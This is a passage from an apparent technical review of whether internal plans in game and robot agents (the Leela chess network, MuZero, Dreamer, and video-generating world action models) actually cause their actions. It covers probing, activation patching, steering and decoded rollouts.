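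The correct move can lead in a middle layer without the network having computed the continuation that makes it correct. The rook capture already has 53% after layer 0, long before the layers in which Jenner and colleagues found the third move's square to matter most. The network may at first simply favour captures and checks, which would also explain why the queen's capture on a7 scores so highly. With over a dozen readings per puzzle, the right move may also come first in one of them by luck.

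### Whether the look-ahead still works

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same pattern as before, but the effects were somewhat smaller. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, patching the third move's landing square hurt the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. In 61.6% of cases, zeroing the single link in L12H12 had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

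In another of their examples, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen sacrifice on f1. The sacrifice has a probability of 88.3% at layer 12 but only 5.8% in the output, and the network retreats its queen to c8 instead. Cutting the one link in L12H12 reduces the 5.8% to 1.0%, so the decoded line still makes the right move more likely, but not by enough for the network to play it.

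A more demanding test is whether look-ahead caused the network to rank the correct move first. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the link in L12H12, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Also cutting a similar link in layer 13 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%.

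Sandmann and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because the same information can travel by other routes. That is reasonable, but the clearest demonstration still covers fewer than half of a selected group of puzzles. In the others, the correct move may have ranked first because of look-ahead that took another route, or for simpler reasons.

The researchers also found that in most forgotten puzzles, the correct move loses first place in the feed-forward step of Leela's last layer. That layer first moves information between squares by attention, then processes each square separately in the feed-forward step. The correct move ranks first in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles after the attention step and, by definition, in none of them after the feed-forward step.

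### A preference for safe moves

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. The first figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles, because their filters keep puzzles that weaker networks fail to solve, and weaker networks tend to fail to find sacrifices. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles without those filters, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

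Leela also has a value head, an output stage that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, its estimate of the player's chance of winning is higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In the rook puzzle, the estimates are 99.5% and 0.9%.

The value head makes these estimates after someone has put each move on the board and run the network again, so they don't show how the network evaluates the position when choosing its move. On average, it estimates a 21.6% chance of winning from the original puzzle position and 75.6% after the correct move. The low first estimate is consistent with the network's own play, because averaging the estimates after every legal move, weighted by how likely the network is to play each one, gives 23.0%. So the network represents the winning line and ranks the line's first move highly for a while, but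 its overall evaluation of the position never indicates a win.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety, and measured this with formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. For each feature c, they calculated how much the network's preferred moves would change it:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability of move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. In ordinary games, early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

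The researchers then steered the network against this preference. They found the direction in the activations that would most increase Δc, averaged it over 10,000 ordinary positions, and added or subtracted the resulting vector at every square. The best setting reduced the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13. It raised the share of puzzles solved in the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the separate forgotten collection.

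### Whether the lens or the steering misleads

A recovery rate of 71.7% doesn't by itself show that a preference for safety had suppressed those moves, because 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and any push towards such moves would find many of them. The steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore lost solutions. With steering, the network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved without it.

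The researchers tested other explanations for the improvement. They chose settings on half of the general puzzles and tested them on the other half, repeating this 200 times, so the improvement isn't an effect of picking the luckiest setting. Fifty random vectors, tuned in the same way, did much worse. The researchers also compared 31 features to see whether steering works only because a feature stands in for captures or checks. Features that track such moves more closely tend to steer better, but the relationship is only moderate. Three of the four safety features steer better than it predicts, with the opponent's threats exceeding the prediction by the widest margin.

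The most informative control steered the network much earlier, at layer 2. For the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain came in the final layer. Steering therefore seems to weaken whatever rejects better lines at the end, since helping the network find them should have produced the gain sooner. Sandmann and colleagues can't say exactly how the network implements this preference, and Stockfish's formulas are only proxies for what Leela computes.

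Leela's output stage learned to read the last layer, so applying the lens to an early vector might produce a confident answer that has little bearing on the network's own computation. Some researchers address this by training a separate translator for each layer. But they train it to reproduce the final answer, which would tend to erase the disagreements between that answer and earlier layers. The version used on Leela has no trained parts. Restoring the constants that the researchers had removed changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles almost the same.

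Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and ages, but they ran the patching, cutting and steering tests on only one network. They cite studies of language models in which late layers replace a correct answer that researchers could read from earlier layers. The pattern may therefore extend beyond chess, though nobody has shown that it has the same cause in language models.

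A middle layer is still not a better guide than the output. On the 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, the layer 13 reading picks the correct move only 76.7% of the time, and the last layer fixes the rest. An observer reading the decoded line would need to know in advance whether the last layer would correct a mistake or introduce one. In the queen sacrifice, an observer who trusted the layer 12 reading would have predicted with 88% confidence that Leela would play the winning move, but it played a different one.

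### What changes with search

In normal use, Leela builds a tree of possible continuations and repeatedly picks which branch to examine next. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far after the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c sets how much exploration to do. A move with a high P gets early attention, and a move that leads to good positions keeps getting it. The program finally plays the move with the most visits.

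This procedure suits forgotten puzzles well. The policy network still gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, so the search usually tries it early. The value head then evaluates the position after the sacrifice, where the win is much easier to recognize, and the high estimate makes the search return to that move. Sandmann and colleagues measured how often the program found the correct move under different search size limits. They also tried a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13.

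| Search limit (positions) | Normal network | Probabilities from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a limit of one position, the program plays the move the network ranks highest. By 2,048 positions, the override has almost no effect on which move the program plays and mainly makes the solution slower to find.

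The override probably comes from a habit of playing safe, which works in most games but which the network carries over to rare positions where safe play loses. Leela's policy network learns by imitating the results of searches. When the researchers ran the kind of search that produces its training examples on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

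With search switched on, the search tree contains plans in addition to the line inside the network. That line can affect the move only through the probabilities and values that the network supplies to the search. The visit counts in the tree determine the move, and a programmer can read them without a probe or a lens.

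## MuZero and Dreamer: pictures decoded from a learned simulator

Leela's programmers gave it the rules of chess, so every node in its search tree is an ordinary chess position. MuZero, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019, searches in a similar way but learns its own simulator instead of being given the rules. Each node in its tree is a vector of numbers, which researchers have to decode into a picture to see what future it represents. They can decode the same kind of picture from Dreamer, a family of agents whose first version also dates from 2019. But MuZero uses its imagined futures to choose each action, while Dreamer uses them only in training.

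### From observation to move in MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which is built from three networks called h, g and f. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and it also learned to play 57 Atari games.

1. The encoder h turns the observations so far into a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
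2. The dynamics network g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and predicts a reward and the next latent state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
3. The prediction network f gives each latent state a set of action probabilities and a value, which estimates the total reward still to come: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).
4. Each simulation follows promising actions down the tree, by a rule much like Leela's, until it adds a new state at some depth l. It then credits the first action with r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ, where γ is a discount on later rewards. The search averages these totals for each action.
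5. After the last simulation, the program picks action a with a probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) counts the visits to that action and T sets how much randomness to allow.

In Schrittwieser and colleagues' experiments, MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. These simulations influence the move through predicted rewards, values and action probabilities. The original MuZero has no decoder, so no step produces a picture.

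### What the training targets leave open

To train the networks, the researchers take a stretch of a recorded game, encode its beginning, and run the dynamics network forward five steps with the actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up three errors at each step:

loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the reward the agent received. The value target z is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The policy target π is the share of visits the search gave each action. The last term only discourages large weights.

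Nothing in this loss compares a latent state with a board or a screen, so the network can encode states in many different ways. Someone could scramble a trained MuZero's latent states with any reversible transformation and adjust the dynamics and prediction networks to unscramble them before each calculation. The rewards, values and probabilities would stay the same, so the search would choose the same moves, but a decoder fitted to the old states would produce nonsense. The network can also discard information. If two scenes lead to the same rewards, values and action probabilities whatever the agent does next, they can share one latent state, and no decoder could tell which scene it came from.

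Researchers call a model that meets this kind of standard *value-equivalent*. Under Grimm and colleagues' definition, as given in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), the model must correctly predict the reward collected over k steps plus the value of wherever the agent ends up, for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A small model can meet this standard and still be inadequate for generating realistic observations (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimizing a variant of MuZero's loss also minimizes a value-equivalence loss for the policy that collected the data.

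### Two latent states for the same moment

MuZero can produce a latent state for a future moment either by predicting it in advance or by encoding the real observation when that moment arrives. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found in *Visualizing MuZero Models* that the two states are often dissimilar.

De Vries and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a control problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each latent state had only four numbers, which they projected into three dimensions and plotted. They then traced one successful drive twice. For the first path, they encoded every real observation. For the second, they encoded only the starting observation and let the dynamics network predict the rest from the same actions. The predicted path ran through a completely different region from the encoded one, and this happened repeatedly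 across experiments. They attribute the gap to the loss, which has no term to keep predicted and encoded states close together.

The researchers also "blindfolded" the agents, showing them real observations only at intervals so that they had to act from predicted states in between. All the agents still solved the task with gaps of up to 10 steps, although the researchers ran the test only once per variant. A predicted state can therefore be far from the encoded one and still support the right actions. A decoder fitted only to encoded states might fail on such a predicted state, so a blurry picture would be weak evidence about the quality of the prediction.

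De Vries and colleagues also tried two extra penalties, one on the distance between predicted and encoded states and one on the errors of an added decoder. Both brought the paths closer together and sped up learning on MountainCar, but neither helped on an easier balancing task. One agent with the distance penalty could go 200 steps, the full length of an episode, without a real observation.

### How the decoded pictures decay

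Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, decoded MuZero's rollouts in five games: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained the decoder together with the agent by minimizing

L = L(MuZero) + λ₁ L(decoder) + λ₂ L(consistency)

The decoder term measures how far decoded pictures are from the real observations, both for encoded states and for states predicted up to five steps ahead. The consistency term pulls predicted and encoded states together. The researchers set λ₁ to 25 and λ₂ to 1 in the Atari games, and λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0 in the board games. They compared each agent with one trained without a decoder.

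| Game | Score with decoder | Score without | Main faults in the decoded pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Blurry stones by 20 steps ahead |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Blurry stones, some in the wrong place |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | No ball, even with no prediction |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Unclear moving objects |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Blurry ball |

The Go and Gomoku scores are ratings, with the agent without a decoder fixed at 1,000, and the others are average game scores.

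Guei and colleagues decoded states 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. In the board games, the decoded boards matched the real ones well over a few steps, and still broadly followed them when the simulator ran from the first move to the end of the game. The Atari pictures followed the real game when the simulator started five steps earlier, but not when it started from the beginning. This may be because training never runs the simulator further than five steps. The pictures were also worse for situations from early in training, which the finished agent rarely meets. Some of these boards contained false stones, and some of the screens were missing bricks or ghosts.

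The missing ball in Breakout suggests that a decoded picture can leave out information the agent uses. The latent state almost certainly contains information about where the ball is, because the player has to hit the ball with a paddle and an agent could hardly score 359 without that information. A likely reason the decoder doesn't draw the ball is that it covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the decoder's loss.

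Guei and colleagues also drew part of a Gomoku search tree, with a decoded board at each node. MuZero receives the list of legal moves only for the current position, so deeper in the tree it can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after somebody has won. The decoded boards were accurate for legal positions and blurry for impossible ones. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had won, and the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. The search was getting correct values from nodes that someone looking at the blurry boards might dismiss as noise.

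### How search copes with a faulty simulator

The search averages many predictions, which can cancel some of their errors. Guei and colleagues write the average for action i as

average = μᵢ + (1/nᵢ) Σ δ

where μᵢ is the action's true value, nᵢ is the number of simulations that tried it, and the δs are their errors. If some predictions are too high and others too low, the average can be close to μᵢ even though the errors grow with depth.

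In Go, averaging values over 15 or 30 successive predicted states gave much smaller errors than using the value of a single state. In Gomoku, the errors levelled off at around 0.2. Averaging made no difference in Pong, where the values tended to be off in the same direction, but the errors stayed within a limited range. An error that shifted every action's value by the same amount wouldn't change which action ranked highest.

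These measurements follow the moves the agent actually played, but a search tree also contains moves it would almost never play. He and colleagues examined those too, using 30 MuZero agents for each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 for Breakout. They had the simulator predict the total reward for every possible short sequence of actions and compared the predictions with the real totals. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

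MuZero can play well despite this partly because its policy network steers the search towards familiar actions. To isolate the simulator's contribution, He and colleagues removed that guidance, giving all actions equal initial weight, and replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts. Planning with the learned simulator then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Searching more doesn't necessarily help either. In Guei and colleagues' tests, larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands.

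The simulator is least accurate for unlikely moves, and the moves an agent rejects are often unlikely. Anyone who decodes a branch to find out why the agent rejected a move may therefore see something that would never have happened. The picture could still be a faithful readout, since the agent may have rejected the move because of that false forecast.

### How much the search contributes

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much worse MuZero performs without search. They trained several versions on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Atari games and controlling simulated bodies. The versions differed in what they used search for. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained agent and 100% is that of full MuZero.

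| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Only one step of look-ahead, for learning | 46.7% |
| Full search to produce learning targets | 68.5% |
| Full search to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but no search after training | 90.3% |
| Full search throughout | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. When search was turned off afterwards, the agent kept at least 87% of its score on six of the eight tasks, but only 55.5% in Go and 32.6% in Acrobot, a task of swinging up and balancing a jointed pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero played Atari well using its policy network alone, and they suggest that this network had gained the benefits of search by the end of training. However, the agents trained by He and colleagues did substantially better with planning than without it throughout training, so the benefit of planning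 varies with the task and the agent.

The policy network could drive a choice without the imagined future, because it can favour an action before the search has examined any future. When it already favours the right action, the rollouts may only confirm the choice. These experiments can't show how often that happens, because they compare scores. Search could change many moves with little effect on the final score, or change a few that decide the game.

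Hamrick and colleagues also swapped the learned simulator for the real game's simulator after training. This removed all errors in the predicted states, but with 25 or more simulations it raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points over the ordinary agent. They then replaced MuZero's search with one that examines every action in turn and relies mainly on predicted values. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator, probably because the values were unreliable for actions that the agent rarely takes. The agent could therefore have chosen badly even if pictures decoded from these futures were perfect. Those pictures would not show the values that the search compares.

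### Dreamer acts from the present state

*Dream to Control* (2019) describes the original Dreamer. Its route from observation to action has two steps:

sₜ ~ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ ~ q(aₜ | sₜ)

The model combines the previous latent state, the previous action and the new observation into a current latent state, and the policy q picks an action from that. Neither step uses a future state. While collecting experience, the agent also adds random noise to the action.

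Rollouts come in during training. From each latent state in a batch of stored experience, the model imagines H steps forward, using actions from the current policy. It predicts the rewards and values along the way and combines them into an estimate V(s) of how good each imagined state is. Training then changes the policy's parameters φ in the direction that raises these estimates:

φ ← φ + α ∇ Σ V(s)

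where α sets the size of the change and the sum covers the imagined states. The imagined futures are therefore causes of the policy, in the sense introduced earlier, but not inputs to its later actions.

When the agent chooses an action, an engineer could still run the simulator forward and decode the result. The video would probably match what the agent does next, because the imagined first action comes from the same policy and latent state as the real one. It would be accurate without influencing the action, though, like network B's plan in the earlier example. The policy network might still do some planning internally, as the Sokoban network does, but the video wouldn't show that plan.

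Dreamer learns its latent states mainly by reconstructing images, so a decoded picture may be a better guide to its latent states than to MuZero's. However, MuZero's rollouts influence its actions more directly than Dreamer's do.

He and colleagues also describe the first three versions of Dreamer as using imagined data only to compute the policy. It is less clear how the newer Dreamer 4 uses imagined data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions it in connection with imagined trajectories for planning and control, which could describe either route.

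In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) added a planner to their own version of Dreamer, which they used as a baseline. The planner takes the policy's proposed actions and 63 random variations, decodes the predicted future for each, and compares the pictures pixel by pixel with an image of the goal. The decoded pictures are therefore part of how the action is chosen, so a decoding error could change what the robot does.

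### When the decoder comes later

A decoder trained with the agent, as in Guei and colleagues' study, passes its errors back to the networks that produce the latent states, so people end up studying a different agent from the one they would have had without the decoder. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero on five tasks. Final performance hardly changed, but the agent started improving sooner on four of the five, and one version that had received no reward on Acrobot began to receive some.

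Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder loss and saw no clear trend in playing strength. Breakout scores stayed between 331 and 384, while the decoded pictures went from mostly wrong at low weights to substantially better at high ones. The clarity of the pictures is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent plays. Similar scores also don't show that the agents choose their moves in the same way.

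The alternative is to train the agent, freeze it, and then fit a decoder to its latent states. This can't change the agent, but the decoder still has to fill every pixel. Where the latent state contains no information about a pixel, the decoder relies on what it learned from its training images.

One example is LeWAM, a model by Hegde and colleagues that predicts both future latent states and robot actions. It learns without a decoder and summarizes each camera frame in 384 numbers. They trained it on simulated tasks and added moving objects that had no effect on the tasks. In PushT, where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, they added a drifting dot and a sliding bar. In Lift, where a robot arm picks up an object, they added two wobbling grey boxes larger than the object.

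After LeWAM was trained, it was frozen and a decoder was fitted to it. The model started from three real frames and ran forward with the actions from a recorded demonstration, and the decoder produced five imagined frames. In PushT, the block was in the right place but its rotation was blurry, and the dot and bar had almost vanished. In Lift, the boxes were either missing or in the wrong place.

Linear probes suggest that LeWAM did not represent where the boxes were, and that their wrong positions in the decoded pictures were therefore not its predictions. Hegde and colleagues measured how much of the variation in an object's position a probe could recover, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For the distracting objects, the score was 0.00 in both tasks, while a comparison model that learns from image reconstruction scored 0.79 in PushT and 0.86 in Lift. The researchers therefore think the decoder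 was hallucinating the boxes. Every training image for Lift contained two boxes, so the decoder could learn to draw them without being able to tell where they were. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but here the decoded pictures also suggest that the positions were missing.

Decoded pictures of objects that matter to the task need checking too. In Lift, the same probes recovered only 42% of the variation in the state of the arm and target object, so the decoder could be supplying some of the detail in a sharp picture of the arm.

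LeWAM's rollouts can still influence the robot's actions when it uses a planner instead of acting directly from its policy. The planner tries out sequences of actions and prefers those whose final imagined state is closest to a goal state. When it searched freely over raw actions, success rates fell to between 3% and 8% for every model tested. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the planner was exploiting errors in the simulators by finding actions that looked good only in imagination, so false futures were driving the robot's behaviour.

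### What a causal test would need

We know from MuZero's algorithm that rewards and values from the rollouts affect the move, but it is unclear whether the event shown in a decoded picture made those values high or low. Suppose MuZero rejects a Gomoku move A in favour of B, and the pictures decoded after A show White building a winning row. An experimenter could test whether that row led MuZero to reject A as follows.

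1. Leave the real observation and its latent state alone, and change the state predicted immediately after A so that the decoded board no longer contains White's row.
2. Recompute everything that follows from that state and run the search again.
3. Check whether visits move from B to A, as the picture implies they should.
4. Repeat with changes of the same size that leave the picture as it was, or that alter an irrelevant stone.

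If edits that don't change the decoded picture affect the search as much as edits that do, the picture is missing something important. The location of the edit also matters. If the search has visited A 100 times, raising the value of one state deep in the tree by 0.5 raises A's average by at most 0.005, so the move would probably stay the same even if the explanation were right. Changing the state immediately after A affects every simulation that passes through that state.

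The experimenter would also need a replacement state that the simulator can handle. A state predicted the same number of steps ahead in another game would be safer than one encoded from a real board without White's row. De Vries and colleagues' results suggest that the encoded state could lie far from the predicted states that normally appear at that point in the tree.

None of the studies cited here ran such a test. Hamrick and colleagues came closest by switching search off and limiting its depth, but this measures how much all the rollouts contribute together, so it doesn't show whether any particular picture explains a move.

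For the original Dreamer, researchers would have to change the rollouts during training. For example, they could remove an obstacle from the imagined rollouts, train a second policy on them, and compare how the two policies behave when the obstacle is really there.

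## Robots that generate a video of the future before they act

Dreamer's imagined rollouts shape its policy during training but are not used when it acts, whereas MuZero's rollouts help choose each move. A newer kind of robot controller, the *world action model*, can resemble either one, depending on how its designers connect its parts. They usually start with a network that can already generate video, then train it on recordings of robots at work to produce both the robot's next movements and a video of what its cameras will show. People could watch this video before the robot moves and treat it as the robot's plan, but the network may compute the movements without using the video.

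### How the video and the actions are connected

Most world action models produce videos and actions by removing noise in steps. In training, the network receives a real example y, such as a stretch of recorded video, mixed with random noise ε:

yₜ = (1 − t)y + tε

The model learns to predict ε − y, the noise minus the example. At run time it starts from pure noise, where t = 1, and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the predicted difference until t = 0. The video stays in a compressed form throughout, and a decoder can turn the result into frames.

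The network has separate groups of vectors for the current camera image, the future video and the actions. Designers control which groups can influence each other by blocking some of the attention between them. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six arrangements within a single framework.

| Arrangement | Connection between video and actions |
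|---|---|
| Unconditional | Neither feeds the other |
| Video-to-action | The video feeds the actions |
| Action-to-video | The actions feed the video |
| Bidirectional | Each can feed the other |
| Joint | The network denoises both together |
| Causally interleaved | Video and actions alternate in time order, and each depends on what came before |

In the action-to-video arrangement, the video predicts what the chosen actions will do, so it can't be the reason for choosing them. In the unconditional arrangement, the video and the actions may agree because both depend on the same camera image. A person watching the video couldn't tell whether the robot uses one of these arrangements or one in which it uses the video to choose its actions.

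The most direct way to make the video affect the robot's actions is what the tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) calls "imagine-then-execute". One model generates a video, and a second, called an *inverse dynamics model*, works out which movements would produce it. Even then, the video may not fully determine the action. *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026) describes a robot whose designers also gave its action model real camera images, which bypass the generated video, so that the model can correct the video's spatial errors.

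### Training on video without producing any

Generating video is slow, so *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether robots need to do it at run time. The model, also called Fast-WAM, learns to predict future video and actions together, but its action vectors can use information from the current image and not from the future video. When controlling a robot, the model skips video prediction, processes the current image once and then denoises a sequence of 32 actions.

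The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let o be the current observation, l the instruction, v the future video and a the actions. A model that imagines first follows

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv

which weighs the actions suited to each possible video by how likely that video is. In practice, the robot generates one video and acts on it. Fast-WAM instead uses p(a | z(o, l)), where z stands for the vectors that the video network computes from the current image and instruction.

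Yuan and colleagues built two versions of Fast-WAM that imagine the future, one that denoises video and actions together and one that generates the video first. They also trained a version without video prediction. The table gives average success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, RoboTwin for two-armed robots and LIBERO for a single arm.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 97.6% |
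| Video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping video generation at run time made almost no difference to performance, but removing it from training lowered scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and about 4 on LIBERO. On a real robot folding towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM, which skips video generation at run time, computed its actions in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for the version that generated the video first.

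In these tests, video prediction mostly influenced the policy through training. Learning to predict real videos shapes the vectors that Fast-WAM's action part takes as input. Unlike Dreamer's policy, the action part learns from recorded demonstrations and never practises inside an imagined world. As with Dreamer, though, a video generated while the robot works could match its movements without influencing them.

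*MoWAM* (2026) reports a similar split for a robot that predicts motion instead of pictures at run time. The robot's success rate fell from 76.0% to 65.7% without the predicted motion, and to 33.1% when the researchers kept the predicted motion but froze the video network instead of training it on future video. But Tang and colleagues found that adding video training to a policy that simply imitates demonstrations lowered success on RoboCasa-GR1, a set of simulated tasks for a two-handed humanoid.

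Versions with similar averages can still behave differently on individual tasks. Yuan and colleagues ran each RoboTwin task 100 times in tidy scenes and 100 times in randomized ones. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 90% of the tidy trials and 97% of the randomized ones, while both versions that imagine the future succeeded in 50% to 57%. The order reversed for moving a stapler onto a pad, where Fast-WAM succeeded in 77% and 64% of trials and the other two in 81% to 89%. Some of this variation may be luck, because the networks were trained separately. But the two versions that imagine the future had similar results on both tasks, which suggests that reading the future changes what the robot does.

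### Unfamiliar conditions

Fast-WAM's tests resembled its training. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison under harder conditions. Both versions used the same video network and training data, and differed only in whether the action vectors could read the future video.

| Test | Can read the future | Can't read it |
|---|---|---|
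| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, never seen in training | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, seen only on video | 69.90% | 5.90% |

For the last row, the most informative one, the researchers trained the video part of each network on recordings of the new tasks that didn't include data on the robot's movements. This raised the success of the version that can read the future by more than 60 points and barely helped the other. Since both networks were trained on the same recordings, the action part could use what the video part had learned only when it had access to the vectors for the future.

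*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with networks trained on DROID, a varied collection of 95,000 real robot demonstrations. In simulated scenes that the networks had never seen, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials, compared with 96.7% for a model that generated the future first. On a physical robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. When asked to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three. It also sometimes missed a grasp and then reached for an unrelated object.

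Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two designs that can access the imagined future when generating actions with matched designs that can't. The designs with access scored 16.14 and 14.93 points higher on LIBERO-Plus, which changes LIBERO's cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions. They scored 2.33 and 4.00 points lower on RoboCasa-GR1, where the test conditions were familiar.

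All these comparisons are between separately trained networks. A network trained with access to the future may learn different habits, which it could then follow without relying much on any particular video. Tang and colleagues recognized this problem and then changed the future inside networks they had already trained.

### Corrupting the future and reversing it

The researchers used the joint and bidirectional arrangements, where one slot holds the earlier part of the predicted future and another holds the later part. A third slot holds the current camera image, which they left alone. They made two kinds of change to the future slots.

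1. To corrupt the content, they mixed each future slot with a fixed pattern of noise at a strength of 0.10, 0.25 or 0.50. They kept the average and the variance of each channel, a set of numbers covering the whole image, the same as before.
2. To reverse the order, they swapped the two slots during the last 25%, the last 50% or all of the denoising steps.

The table gives the effects of the strongest changes.

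| Effect | Familiar conditions (RoboCasa-GR1) | Changed conditions (LIBERO-Plus) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in actions from noise | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Change in actions from reversal | 2.30–2.41% | 12.79–14.36% |
| Drop in success from noise | Not substantial | Not substantial |
| Drop in success from reversal | 6.08–11.08 points | 24.24–32.37 points |

The reversal results show that the generated future influences the robot's actions at run time, since the researchers changed nothing else. The influence also appears much greater in unfamiliar conditions. However, the two columns come from different robots, tasks and trained networks, so conditions may not account for the whole difference.

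Tang and colleagues conclude that the actions depend mainly on how the future is organized in time and hardly at all on its exact content. The noise test does not fully support the second claim. In the joint arrangement, the network denoises the video and the actions together, so the action part has been trained to extract information from a video that is still noisy. It could therefore tolerate noise and still depend on the video's content.

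Reversal also changes what the video shows. If the earlier slot contains a gripper reaching for a cup and the later one contains the gripper lifting it, then after the swap the cup is in the air before the gripper has reached it. Anyone watching the decoded video would notice this. The robot therefore seems to depend on something visible, the order of events. Fine details such as texture and sharp edges probably matter much less, although they make a generated video look convincing.

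The results also don't show that the robot follows the video. Tang and colleagues measured how far the actions moved, but not whether they moved in the direction that the reversed video implied. A reversed video is also unlike anything the network saw in training, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input.

Other work suggests that people would struggle to pick out which parts of a video matter. In *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026), disturbing a video network's internal vectors one image location at a time had a significant effect on the predicted action, even in areas unrelated to the task. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) reports that sensitivity to the near, middle and distant parts of the imagined future varies with how far the robot has got in its task.

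*FlowWAM* (2026) offers weaker evidence that motion is what matters. Its robot succeeded more often on tasks where it predicted motion more accurately. This is only a correlation, and some tasks may be hard both to predict and to carry out.

### Acting on a video that nobody could watch

If the action part doesn't need a sharp picture, the robot may not need to finish the video. Zhou and colleagues tested a network that normally denoises its imagined future in ten steps. Without retraining it, they stopped updating that future after a chosen number of steps. With just one step, the network scored 8.2 to 89.8 points higher across four tests than the version without access to the imagined future. Running more steps added at most 1.8 points, and in one test it made the results slightly worse.

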